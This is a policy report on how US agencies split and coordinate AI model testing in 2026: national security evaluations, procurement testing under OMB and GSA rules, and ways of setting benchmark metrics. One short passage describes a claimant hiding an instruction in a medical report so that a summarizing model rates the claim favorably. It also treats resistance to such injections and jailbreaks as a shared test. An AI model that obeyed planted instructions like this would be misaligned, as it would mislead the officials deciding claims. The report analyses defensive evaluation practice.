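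Hickok contrasts this with drug approvals and car safety, where agencies publish at least some of their criteria and keep records that courts or independent experts can eventually review. The order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress or give a role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, similarly objected that the public will not learn the criteria or the reasoning behind any result.

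Defenders of classification can reply that publishing a hacking test may help hackers, a risk that doesn't arise with publishing a drug trial. They can add that Congress's intelligence committees can examine secret programs in closed sessions. These are good reasons to hide the tasks, but much weaker reasons to hide the number of tasks, the error rate or the general skills tested. A closed briefing is also only a partial substitute for outside review, since few legislators could judge a benchmark without technical help.

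Ropes & Gray warned that developers may not know in advance whether a model will pass the threshold, and that they can't comment on the criteria, as they normally could when a federal agency sets a standard. A company planning a launch therefore can't tell whether to set aside an extra month. Foreign developers also worry that their own governments may object if they hand a model to an American intelligence agency.

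The framework partly addresses this, since a developer can ask about a model while it is still in development. This helps large companies with cleared staff and regular contact with the NSA more than it helps small ones. It also helps less if the model improves a lot late in training, because an early "no" may then be out of date. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported critics' fear that the secrecy lets the government decide who gets a head start. Even a company that takes part may learn little, because the order provides for sharing assessments only "as appropriate", and Hickok suspects that developers without clearances may not see their own results.

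As a compromise, the Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as third-party assessors, with federal agencies still making the final decision. These centers already have secure facilities and cleared staff, and they don't rely on money from AI developers. They could check the benchmark without exposing the tasks, though this would take some extra time. But the centers depend on contracts with the Defense Department, which the NSA is part of. They would probably be good at finding a faulty task or a scoring error, but less willing to tell the department, their main customer, that it had set the threshold in the wrong place.

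## How testing is divided among agencies

The Center and the NSA both test hacking because the government divides the work by both subject and secrecy. Hacking, nuclear weapons, biology and military use each need different specialists, and some tests rely on data that people without security clearances may not see. A subject can therefore have two testers, one for classified tests and one for unclassified tests. Biology seems to have an unclassified tester but no known classified one.

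### The 2024 memorandum

*National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024) set out both divisions three months before Biden left office. It directed the Center to serve as developers' main contact and to lead voluntary, unclassified testing of models before release. The tests were to cover hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and "system autonomy", or how far a model can act without human direction. Where appropriate, they were also to cover risks to privacy, free expression and civil rights, which the Center's current mandate doesn't mention.

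Biden assigned testing for nuclear risk to the Energy Department, whether or not the tests were classified. The department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, had to test whether a model could help someone build a nuclear bomb or spread radioactive material. It had to finish its initial evaluations of a frontier model within 30 days of receiving it, and to test the model both as delivered and, where appropriate, after extra training that might improve its performance. That is a tougher test than the Center gave GLM-5.2, because the Center's staff did not remove the refusals trained into that model.

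The NSA was responsible for classified testing of how much a model could help attackers break into computers. Its AI Security Center had 120 days to develop the ability to run these tests quickly and systematically.

Biden split the classified work on biology and chemistry among Energy, Homeland Security and the Center, although Lawfare, an online journal on national security law, summarized it as Homeland Security's responsibility. The three were to write a plan for future tests together. Homeland Security would then supply information about threats and help interpret results, while Energy set up a pilot project with facilities for the tests. The plan also had to include safeguards so that nobody would mistake the tests for "offensive capability development". That mistake is a real risk because a laboratory that checks whether a model's instructions for making a pathogen work may have to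 do some of what a weapons maker would do.

Three rules connected these programs:

- Any agency that tested a model for safety had to share the results with the Center within 30 days, subject to the usual protections for classified information.
- If any agency found that a model could seriously harm public safety, the Center would be the main channel for telling the developer.
- The Center had to report to the president at least once a year, through the national security adviser, on what the tests had found, whether the developers' fixes worked and how good the testing methods were. Energy had to send a separate annual report on nuclear risks.

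The rules left agencies free to test models they were thinking of buying and kept the Center from judging whether a model was suitable for military or intelligence work.

The earliest testing deadline was February 21, 2025, a month after Biden left office. His administration therefore never had to run the system it designed, so its record is little evidence of whether the design would have worked.

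### What still applies

President Trump left the memorandum formally in force for more than 16 months, until June 5, 2026, when the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded and replaced it, along with "associated guidance". Trump addressed the new memorandum to 15 officials, but not to the Commerce secretary.

Biden's assignments therefore no longer bind anyone, and the parts that survive depend on other documents. The Center is still industry's main contact and leads unclassified evaluations, because Commerce wrote both jobs into its mandate. The NSA's classified hacking tests are now based on the executive order Trump had signed three days earlier. Trump has published no replacement instruction for nuclear risk. Energy still has the weapons laboratories and the secret data, however, so no other agency could easily take over that work.

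Nothing public has replaced the 30-day rule, the annual reports or the plan for classified biological and chemical tests. Trump ordered a classified annex to the new memorandum, due within 90 days, which might restore some of them, but outsiders can't tell whether it does.

In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, two former officials read the change differently. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, contrasts Biden's reliance on NIST with a new approach that "brings testing in-house" at the security agencies. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change. Horowitz is closer to the truth about AI that soldiers and intelligence officers use, since Biden had also left the testing of those systems to the agencies using them. But Nguyen is right that NIST's role has shrunk. Trump rescinded both the civilian and military parts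 of Biden's memorandum, and for the most part replaced only the military part.

The new memorandum also gives the security agencies a job that overlaps with NIST's. The NSA director, acting for the secretary of war, and the director of national intelligence had until October 3, 2026, to submit standard methods for testing AI used in national security. The president's science adviser and the national cyber director review the methods before any publication. The memorandum mentions no role for NIST in this work, although NIST writes AI testing guidelines for everyone else. The director of national intelligence must also give priority to analyzing foreign AI, while the Center leads assessments of adversaries' systems. Their work could be complementary, since intelligence agencies can learn things about a Chinese developer that nobody could learn by testing its model, but Trump did not order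 the agencies and the Center to share what they find.

### The AI Action Plan

The Center has a stronger claim to lead under the AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan contains more than 90 recommendations and names NIST in over 25 of them, according to NIST's March 2026 presentation. The think tank CNAS (2025) published the text with comments from its staff. The main evaluation tasks are:

- test frontier models for national security risks, with the Center leading and agencies that know about weapons and hacking taking part
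- assess adversaries' AI systems for security holes, foreign influence and backdoors, again under the Center's lead
- build national security tests and keep them up to date, which the Center would do with security agencies and research institutions
- recruit leading AI researchers into NIST, Energy, Defense and the intelligence agencies
- publish guidance that helps federal agencies run their own evaluations

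The plan lists these tasks as "recommended policy actions", so it doesn't oblige the NSA or Energy to follow the Center's lead. Caleb Withers, a researcher at CNAS, welcomed the plan as "doubling down" on the Center's central role, after doubts about whether the Center would survive the change of administration. That was a fair reading in 2025, but about ten months after the plan, Trump issued a binding order on hacking tests that gave the main decision to the NSA director.

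The plan also made the division by subject less clear. Biden had explicitly excluded nuclear risk from the Center's work, but the plan has the Center lead on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons "in collaboration with" expert agencies. The Center's current mandate mentions only hacking, biology and chemical weapons as examples. In practice the Energy Department must do most of the nuclear work because it has the experts, but the two agencies could reasonably disagree about who is in charge.

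The plan also asks NIST to bring companies and researchers together in industries such as health care, energy and agriculture to develop standards and measure how much AI raises productivity at realistic tasks. By March 2026 NIST was planning pilot projects in manufacturing and cybersecurity, and holding roundtables with the White House science office on obstacles to using AI in health care, finance and education. This work is about whether AI is useful, so it would not replace a regulator's check that a medical system is safe.

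The table shows how the work was divided in December 2026.

| Subject | Responsible agency | Source of the duty | Current status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking, unclassified | The Center | Commerce mandate; Action Plan | Active, with results on American models mostly confidential |
| Hacking, classified | NSA, with Treasury and CISA helping to design the test | June 2026 executive order | Framework finished in August 2026, benchmark secret |
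| Nuclear and radiological | Energy, through the NNSA | 2024 memorandum, now rescinded | No public replacement, but Energy keeps the expertise |
| Biological and chemical, unclassified | The Center | Commerce mandate; Action Plan | Active, with help from other agencies |
| Biological and chemical, classified | Energy, Homeland Security and the Center were to plan it | 2024 memorandum, now rescinded | No public replacement |
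| Military and intelligence use | The agency that will use the system | June 2026 memorandum | Standard methods were due October 3, 2026 |
| Foreign models | The Center; the director of national intelligence analyzes foreign AI more broadly | Commerce mandate; Action Plan; June 2026 memorandum | The Center has published several assessments |
| Health care, finance and other sectors | NIST brings the parties together | Action Plan | Early work on productivity and obstacles to use |

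### Who coordinates the testers

The TRAINS Taskforce, which the Center chairs, is the only one of the coordinating bodies set up specifically to test models. NIST announced it in November 2024 to carry out Biden's memorandum. It covers nuclear, chemical and biological security, hacking, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Members are supposed to lend experts and equipment, develop tests together, and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises, in which testers act as attackers. The Department of Energy brought ten of its national laboratories into the taskforce.

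The Defense Department took part through the NSA and the Pentagon's AI office, which was renamed the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026. The Pentagon said the new name left the mission unchanged (Military AI, *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'*, 2026). A week later, experts were urging the Pentagon to tell the public as much about the office as it used to (Vincent, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, 2026).

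Very little is known about what the taskforce has produced. NIST's March 2026 presentation describes the taskforce's members and goals, including passing findings to security agencies "for use in their mission space", but lists no report or benchmark from it. The taskforce may well have done useful work in secret. Its growing membership suggests that agencies find it worth attending, but is weak evidence about the quality of the tests.

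The Center can call a TRAINS meeting, propose a joint test and ask for results, but it cannot order the NSA to share a finding or the Energy Department to lend a laboratory. Under the former 30-day rule, the Center could cite a presidential instruction when another agency was slow. Its current mandate to coordinate with the other agencies comes from the Commerce secretary and doesn't bind them.

Other agencies can give orders, but only within their own areas. The NSA director can designate a model as covered, but cannot make a company hand over an unreleased one. CISA can issue binding directives that require civilian agencies to secure their networks, including by fixing a flaw that a model had found, but it has no similar power over AI developers.

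The White House offices have more standing but little formal power. Frazier (2026), in *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them*, explains that Congress created the Office of the National Cyber Director in 2021 to coordinate cyber policy but gave it few powers that the president did not already have. The office has about 85 staff and cannot oversee other agencies' cybersecurity spending. Its influence depends largely on how close its director is to the president. Frazier recounts that Trump called off the signing of an earlier draft AI order hours before the ceremony without warning Cairncross, the national cyber director, or Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Frazier wants Congress to give the director "primary responsibility" for national cyber strategy, as it gave the US trade representative for trade policy.

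Cairncross and Bessent were also at odds with each other. In June 2026, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reported that Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved in AI, while Bessent and allies thought Cairncross was moving too slowly. At the time, both Cairncross and the Center's director were holding technical meetings in Washington. Companies could easily have left these meetings unsure whose requests took priority.

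On October 4, 2026, Trump added another coordinator, the Super Intelligence Force. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) lists its leaders as Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law. Other reports named four leaders. The Force will consult AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Trump said the Force would coordinate the government's work on AI but did not say what powers it would have (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026).

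Clayton already oversees the intelligence agencies, but that post carries no authority over Commerce. Unless Trump gives the Force more authority, it can only ask the Center for a test or a result. Officials may still treat such a request as an order if they believe the president is behind it. The Force could therefore be the strongest coordinator, but an unpredictable one, because its influence could disappear as soon as the president lost interest.

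### One model with two dangerous abilities

Suppose an American company is finishing a closed model that is very good at finding software flaws and answers difficult questions about viruses. The company has an agreement with the Center and wants to give the model to selected partners on March 1.

The company first has to deal with two parts of the government, giving the Center access under their agreement and separately asking under the August framework whether the model is "covered". The Center took about three weeks to test GLM-5.2, and the framework allows the government up to 30 days. If the NSA waited for the Center to finish, testing could take more than seven weeks. It could be over in 30 days if someone arranged for them to work at the same time.

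Both agencies then test the model's hacking ability. Suppose the model solves 35% of the tasks at the NSA and 58% at the Center. The Center's tasks may be easier, but the Center could also have allowed two attempts and the NSA only one. A model with a 35% chance of solving a task on one try has about a 58% chance with two independent tries, so the agencies could have measured the same ability. If each reported only a percentage, a White House official would wrongly conclude that the results conflict. Testing twice can still be useful because a second team may catch a mistake in the first team's setup, but only if the teams compare their methods, which the June order doesn't require.

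For biology, the Center runs its unclassified questions and asks specialists from other TRAINS agencies to judge the answers. A Homeland Security scientist might recognize one answer as the solution to a problem that, according to a classified report, held back a foreign weapons program. The scientist could tell a colleague at the Center who has the right clearance, but neither could explain it to the company's engineers unless the engineers were cleared too. Even asking the company to block that topic might reveal what the government knows.

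The company might then receive only a vague warning that its model is too helpful in biology, and its engineers couldn't reproduce the problem or check that they had fixed it. Blocking a much wider range of questions would be safer but would make the model less useful to ordinary researchers. Intelligence agencies partly address this kind of problem by writing a second version of a report that leaves out the secret evidence. Here, that version could describe the general type of question and how serious the problem is, though this would work less well if the danger lay in one specific detail.

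The Center can send its unclassified results to the NSA or Homeland Security, so secrecy is much less of an obstacle in that direction. Officials with clearances therefore tend to see the most complete set of findings, which gives a security agency or a White House office a practical advantage over the Center in combining them.

Somebody has to combine the test results, because a model's biological and hacking abilities could be more dangerous together. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and the Action Plan relies on this screening as a defense against biological weapons. A model that could help both design such a sequence and break into the screening software would weaken that defense. If it scored 45% on both tests, and the threshold for each was 50%, it would pass both without either test measuring the combined risk.

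The NSA director's designation would not solve this, because it depends only on hacking. Under Biden's memorandum, agencies would have sent the Center all their results except those too secret to share with it, and the Center would have sent its own findings to the national security adviser. No public document now assigns anyone the job of collecting every agency's results. TRAINS could do it if its members cooperated. Cairncross and Kratsios, the science adviser, are better placed, since the NSA director must consult both of them and the Center's officials have been reporting informally to the White House. But their offices are small and have many other duties, and neither has a laboratory that could rerun a doubtful test.

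### Three ways to coordinate

One agency could run all the tests. The company in the example would make one agreement, hand over its model once and get one answer, and the same staff would see both the hacking and the biology results. But, as Uren pointed out, no agency has all the expertise. The Center, for example, would need nuclear weapons designers and far more than $10 million a year. Relying on one agency is also risky, because a problem there could hold up all federal testing. Parts of the NSA lost access to one of Anthropic's best models when the NSA's parent department fell out with the company. The Center lost two directors within months.

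At the other extreme, each agency could run its own program and exchange results with the rest. The specialists would stay in charge of their subjects, and a failure at one agency would leave the others working. But exchanging results gets complicated quickly. Among $n$ agencies there are

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

pairs, so ten agencies would have 45 channels to maintain, each with its own questions about clearances, company secrets and formats. Agencies are also most likely to stop sharing when a finding is embarrassing or secret, which may be exactly when the others need it.

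A hub would avoid much of this. One agency would set common methods and collect the results, while specialists ran the tests. Ten agencies would need only nine channels, one between the hub and each of the others. The hub wouldn't have to see secret tasks to set rules on how many attempts a model gets, how much computing power it may use and how to report uncertainty. In the example, such rules would have made it clear at once that the two hacking scores were compatible. The main danger is that the hub picks a bad method and everyone copies it. Common rules could also fit some subjects badly, since a computer can check whether a hacking attempt worked but usually can't check whether advice about a virus is sound.

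Biden's memorandum came closest to this arrangement, and NIST's March 2026 presentation still called the Center a "central hub". By December the system looked more like separate programs than a hub. NIST was writing guidelines for evaluators generally, while the NSA and the director of national intelligence were writing their own for national security. The Energy Department, which does both kinds of work, might have to follow both sets of guidelines.

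A hub seems the best of the three for models like the one in the example, because it keeps the specialists and still lets someone see all the results. It would need a deadline for sharing results, a cleared official who receives all of them, and a president willing to enforce the deadline when an agency ignores it. It wouldn't need control over the other agencies' budgets or staff.

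## How agencies test the AI they buy and use

Federal agencies also test AI models because they want to use them. An office that processes disability claims needs to know whether a system can do that work well enough, with the office's own files and staff, at a price it can afford. It has little interest in whether the model could break into a power company.

### What a buyer needs to know

A national security tester looks for the worst that a determined person could do with a model, and so gives it good tools and several attempts, since a hacker who tries ten times needs only one success. An agency buying a model needs to know how well it will work for an ordinary employee in daily use. A caseworker, for example, needs every summary to be right. If a model has a 95% chance of summarizing a file correctly, and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets 20 files in a row right is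 $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%.

An agency buying AI has to test the model together with its own documents, the software around the model and the people who read the output, because they all affect the result. If the work is easy, a cheap model with mediocre benchmark scores may well be the better purchase.

### The agreement between GSA and the Center

GSA and the Center announced their memorandum of understanding on March 18, 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), the Center would help GSA and its partner agencies work out how to evaluate performance, security and functionality on GSA's USAi platform. The two also planned guidelines for testing a system before adoption and tools for measuring how well it works afterward. Washington Technology's *GSA, NIST partner to craft evaluation standards for AI tools* listed common benchmarks and hands-on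 research with federal workers among the partnership's subjects.

Accounts differ on who does the testing. Hansen, writing for MeriTalk, reported that the Center would choose the benchmarks and conduct the hands-on tests. GSA's announcement said that the Center would provide tools and guidance to help GSA do both. GSA's version is more plausible, since the Center's small budget would hardly pay for tests at dozens of agencies.

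More than 25 agencies were using USAi by June 2026, and GSA planned to add 16 more by the end of the year (Bordoloi, 2026, *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies*). One careful test of a model could therefore save about 40 agencies from each running their own.

GSA and the Center do not appear to have published any test results or checklists from the agreement, though they may have shared some with agencies privately. GSA began charging for USAi in September, after a free first year. Ryan Palmer, who leads the design of GSA's AI systems, argued in October that agencies still save months because GSA handles the "boring" work of acquisition and testing (FedScoop, *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?*, 2026). Agencies that pay for this work have good reason to ask what GSA tested and how.

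### What OMB requires

OMB issued two memoranda on April 3, 2025, one on using AI and one on buying it. As of early July 2026, OMB's list of memoranda showed no replacement for either, so both still appear to be in force. Neither covers AI in national security systems, and the testing rules don't apply to the intelligence agencies.

The strictest rules are in OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). They apply only to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, or certain other important interests. OMB presumes that this includes AI used in medical diagnosis, in deciding claims for benefits and in identifying criminal suspects. For a high-impact use, an agency must:

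- test the system before deployment in a way that reflects the results it expects in real use, if necessary by querying the vendor's service or giving the vendor test data
- write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, data, costs and likely effects, have someone at the agency who did not help develop the system review it, and have an official sign to accept the risk
- keep monitoring the system for poor performance and harm, including after changes to the system or its use
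- train the operators, provide human oversight and, where appropriate, give people affected by a decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal

Agencies had a year to document that they were doing this, and must stop using any high-impact system that doesn't comply. But an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system if the officer concludes in writing that meeting it would increase risks overall or create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year, and the agency must publish a summary. Small, temporary pilots are exempt if the officer certifies them, though they should still follow the rules where practicable.

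This system is weak because the agency checks itself. The chief AI officer decides on waivers and has a reason to grant them, because OMB also makes that officer responsible for promoting AI in the agency. The reviewer of the impact assessment works for the same agency, and OMB sets no minimum score. However, an outside tester would know much less about the agency's work, and the published summaries at least let outsiders see when an agency has granted itself a waiver.

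An agency can also avoid the rules by deciding that a use is not high-impact. OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses includes screening job applicants, but in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management said that AI that helps evaluate applicants probably falls outside the category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). Both positions are possible because OMB's definition depends on whether the AI's output is a "principal basis" for the decision. A model's score may matter little if a manager reads every application, but if the manager reads only the 20 that the model ranked highest, the ranking has in effect eliminated the other applicants.

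The buying rules apply more widely. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) requires agencies to test what vendors offer "to the greatest extent practicable" before choosing. Contracts must let the agency keep evaluating the system, for example every three or six months. When the agency runs its own evaluation, it must use data it has defined itself, which should be inaccessible to the vendor and as close as possible to what the system will handle in use. If the agency lets the vendor do the testing instead, it must ask for enough detail to verify or reproduce the results where practicable.

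OMB also tells agencies to review periodically, where practicable, whether a system is worth its cost, and to decide in advance what would make them stop using it. These rules are sensible, but phrases such as "where practicable" allow a busy agency to do little.

A third memorandum, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), deals with political bias. It gave agencies until March 11, 2026, to require terms on accuracy and neutrality in contracts for language models, and to let users report outputs that break those terms. The memorandum expires after two years unless OMB extends it. Vendors must provide documents that include scores on accuracy and bias benchmarks, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*. These scores help agencies narrow the choice, but a vendor can pick flattering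 ones, as the gap between DeepSeek's own benchmarks and the Center's showed.

GSA has since given the government stronger contractual rights. Under a clause that took effect on October 19, 2026, the government may run automated assessments of a language model for truthfulness, safety and bias, and may suspend use of the model at any time. The vendor has seven days to report a change that significantly weakens the model's safeguards or performance (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Unlike the Center, GSA can back up a complaint to a vendor by stopping its own use of the product.

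### Medical AI at Veterans Affairs

An agency that buys AI needs its own data. Suppose the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large hospital system, buys an AI tool that flags scans for possible cancer. In the vendor's tests, the tool caught 90% of cancers and wrongly flagged 10% of healthy patients.

In a specialist clinic where 100 of every 1,000 patients have cancer, the system would flag 90 of them, along with 90 of the 900 healthy patients, so half of its warnings would be right. In a general screening program where only 10 of every 1,000 have cancer, it would flag 9 of them and 99 healthy patients, so only about one warning in 12 would be right. Doctors there might start ignoring the warnings. The system is equally accurate in both places, and the vendor's figures alone would not show the problem.

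OMB presumes that diagnosis is high-impact, so the department would have to test such a system before using it and monitor it afterward. It may struggle to do so. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the department's uses of AI grew between 2023 and 2024, and that the department had difficulty complying with federal AI policies, hiring AI staff, and getting enough technical resources and money.

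### The Defense Department's framework

In its defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, Congress required the Defense Department to write a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses, and guidelines for those it is considering (U.S. Congress, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533*, 2025). The head of the Pentagon's AI office leads the team responsible, which is drawn from across the department, including the military services and combatant commands. The framework must cover performance standards, testing procedures, documentation, security and ethics, and the level of assessment must depend on the risk of each use.

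The secretary had to set up the team by June 1, 2026, and the framework is due a year later. The department must then assess all its "major" AI systems by January 1, 2028. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the first deadline.

A system counts as major only if it has at least 500 users a year in the department and is tied to an information system whose failure or compromise would do serious harm. The user threshold makes sense for office software, but the number of users is a poor measure of how dangerous a system is. The required assessment could cover a personnel system with 600 users but exclude a tool that helps 40 analysts choose targets.

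The department may also lack the people to do this well. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that by February 2026 the department had 378 uses of AI and left most of the work of using AI responsibly to its individual services and agencies. GAO recommended that the Pentagon's AI office define each participant's role in the forum meant for resolving problems, and how often it meets. The central office for responsible AI had filled only three of its ten authorized positions, according to Oliverio (2026), *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. With so few staff, the office would find it hard to notice if a service tested one of its uses badly.

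The same act also requires the intelligence agencies to set testing standards for common uses of AI, with the amount of testing depending on the risk, according to Lawfare. Civilian, military and intelligence buyers could end up with three different sets of rules for the same commercial model. But Congress required the Pentagon's framework to include procedures for accepting assessments by other federal agencies, so a test by the Center could count toward the Pentagon's requirements.

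### Two agencies buying the same model

The National Archives memorandum *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* lists summarizing documents among the common federal uses of AI. Suppose a benefits agency and a complaints office buy the same model to summarize case files. Officials at the benefits agency use the summaries to decide disability claims, while clerks at the complaints office use them to send each complaint to the right team.

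GSA tests the model on a common set of documents and finds that 4% of its summaries leave out an important fact. Each agency then wants to know the average value of using the model on one file:

$$V = S - C - e(1-d)L.$$

Here $S$ is the value of the staff time saved, $C$ is the cost of running the model and checking its work, $e$ is the share of summaries with a serious omission, $d$ is the share of those omissions that staff catch, and $L$ is the cost of each omission they miss.

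Suppose staff at both agencies catch half the omissions. At the benefits agency, the model saves $20 of staff time per file and costs $4. A missed omission costs $1,500 on average, because a disabled person may wrongly lose income and have to appeal. The expected loss from errors is 0.04 × 0.5 × $1,500, or $30 per file, so the agency loses $14 on each one. At the complaints office, the model saves $8 per file and costs $1. A missed omission there costs $25, because someone only has to forward a complaint. The expected loss from errors is 50 cents per file, so the office gains $6.50 on each one.

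So the complaints office should buy the model and the benefits agency should not, although both had the same test result. The benefits agency could also check more carefully. If that raised the cost of checking from $4 to $9 per file but caught 90% of omissions, the expected loss would fall to $6 and the agency would gain $5 per file.

The 4% figure may not hold at the benefits agency, whose files might contain hundreds of pages of scanned medical notes. With the original level of checking, the agency breaks even at an omission rate of about 2.1%. If its staff checked 140 randomly chosen files and found no serious omissions, they could be 95% confident that the rate was below that. At an hour per file, this would take one person less than four weeks.

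Security tests are easier for agencies to share. For example, a claimant could hide an instruction in a medical report telling the model to describe the claim as strong. The Center could measure once, for all agencies, how often the model follows such instructions. The possible damage would still depend on what each agency allows the model to do, since a model that can also approve payments is much more dangerous than one that only writes summaries.

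| Measurement | Who can measure it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on common documents | GSA or the Center, once for all agencies | The model and the documents are the same for everyone |
| Resistance to hidden instructions and jailbreaks | GSA or the Center, once for all agencies | The same attacks can threaten every user |
| Damage from a successful attack | Each agency | It depends on what the agency lets the system do |
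| Omissions in real case files | Each agency | Files differ in length, quality and subject |
| Share of errors that staff catch | Each agency | It depends on training, workload and the time allowed for checking |
| Cost of a missed error | Each agency | A delayed complaint does less harm than a lost benefit |
| Accuracy for different groups of people | Each agency | Agencies serve different populations |

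The shared results also hold only for the version and settings tested. If the benefits agency uses a cheaper version of the model or different instructions, the 4% figure may no longer apply.

NIST is already working on both shared and local measurements. In July, NIST (2026) launched a voluntary program that tests models on data kept from their developers, with common metrics and scoring. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a four-stage method that NIST drafted to help organizations design their own evaluations. This fits the view of Kratsios, the president's science adviser, who wanted NIST to develop a common framework and leave sector-specific metrics to industry, according to Hansen. But agencies would have to choose the metrics for the government's own case files, because only they know the consequences of an error.

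The law and OMB's rules favor sharing what agencies learn about AI with one another, but agencies have been slow to organize it. OMB told agencies in 2025 to reuse one another's assessments of AI performance, and told GSA to build an online repository of tools and advice for buying AI. A year later, GAO reviewed 13 AI purchases at Defense, Homeland Security, GSA and Veterans Affairs. It recommended that all four require their officials to collect lessons systematically for other agencies to use, and all four agreed. Contracts could still prevent agencies from sharing test results. OMB bars terms that would stop an agency from "internally disclosing" a vendor's test results, but it is unclear whether "internally" includes disclosure to another agency.

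## How a common metric is set

Agencies can use one another's test results only if they produce and interpret them in the same way. The Center began writing guidance on this in January 2026 with AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmarks, in which software scores the answers. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft has three stages: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analyzing and reporting the results. Comments closed in March, and NIST does not appear to have issued a final version. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, used the draft as a main source for *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), its guidance for outside testers. Both documents are voluntary.

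### From a concern to a set of tasks

Suppose officials worry that a model could help an untrained criminal break into a water company's network. Testers can't measure that risk directly, so they first have to define a capability they can test, such as whether the model can get from an ordinary employee's account to the computer that controls the pumps without human help. The International Network advises evaluators to write down the definition in advance, along with anything it leaves out. The definition in this example leaves out tricking employees with fake emails, so a low score would not show that water companies are safe from the model.

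The tasks then have to represent the capability. If all of them involved the same brand of control software, a high score might show only that the model knew that brand. The tasks also need a suitable range of difficulty. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that testers can no longer learn much about new models from many biology tasks, and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that may matter more for real-world risk. An overall average can hide such gains. Suppose a test has 150 easy tasks, which every model solves, and 50 hard ones. If a new model solves 25 of the hard tasks and its predecessor solved 5, the overall score rises from 77.5% to 87.5%, while the score on the hard tasks rises from 10% to 50%.

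Even good written tasks may not predict what people can do with a model's help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory work that modeled recovering a virus from genetic material. Language models already did well on biology benchmarks, but 5.2% of the novices with access to a model completed the work, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet.

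Those percentages amount to about four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect, even a near doubling of the completion rate. The result is also out of date. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' transcripts and found that the 2025 models often gave wrong advice, while 2026 models did better. A government metric for biology therefore needs occasional trials with people, which the agencies have to repeat as models improve.

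### Running and scoring the tasks

Next, the tester chooses the prompts, tools and budget. Getting a model's best performance usually takes some experimenting, but a tester who keeps rewriting the prompt until the score rises has partly fitted the prompt to those tasks. To prevent this, the International Network suggests tuning the setup on 70–80% of the tasks and calculating the final score only on the 20–30% set aside.

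This makes the score from a small benchmark less precise. With 200 tasks, the final score would depend on only 40 to 60 of them. With 50 tasks, a score of 62% has a 95% margin of error of about 13 points, meaning that the score would fall within 13 points of the true rate in 95 of 100 repeated tests. Using all 200 tasks would reduce the margin to about 7 points. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb, and an agency with thousands of tasks could tune on a much smaller share.

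The unit of the budget can also favor one model over another. In November 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis used the same agent software to test models on 161 tasks that involved interpreting scientific images. According to its *VIALS-AA* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 59%, but Sonnet called its tools 3.6 times as often. A tight limit on tool calls would probably have hurt Sonnet much more. For a test of criminal misuse, a limit in dollars seems better, since a criminal is more likely to run out of money than tool calls.

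Then the tester has to decide how to combine several attempts at a task. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving each task on any one try, and it gets three independent tries. Its expected score is 80% if the tester averages the tries, 99% ($1-0.2^3$) if one success is enough, and 51% ($0.8^3$) if all three tries must succeed. Artificial Analysis used the strictest rule, so Gemini 4 Carbon's leading score of 64% means it got 103 of the 161 tasks right every time. Many models solved a similar number of tasks at least once, and the top scorers stood out mainly for their consistency.

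Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) urges NIST to make consistency a standard part of evaluation. The Princeton team tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. The argument is strongest for an agency that wants to use a model every day. It is weaker for criminal misuse, because a criminal can often discard failed attempts and use the one that works, though consistency still matters if a failed break-in would alert the defenders.

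The last step is marking the answers. If testers use another AI model as the judge, the International Network recommends comparing its marks with human marks on a representative sample. Answer keys need checking as well. The Princeton University researchers found that errors in the answer key of a customer service benchmark made models look overconfident when they were right.

### Accuracy on one benchmark and on similar tasks

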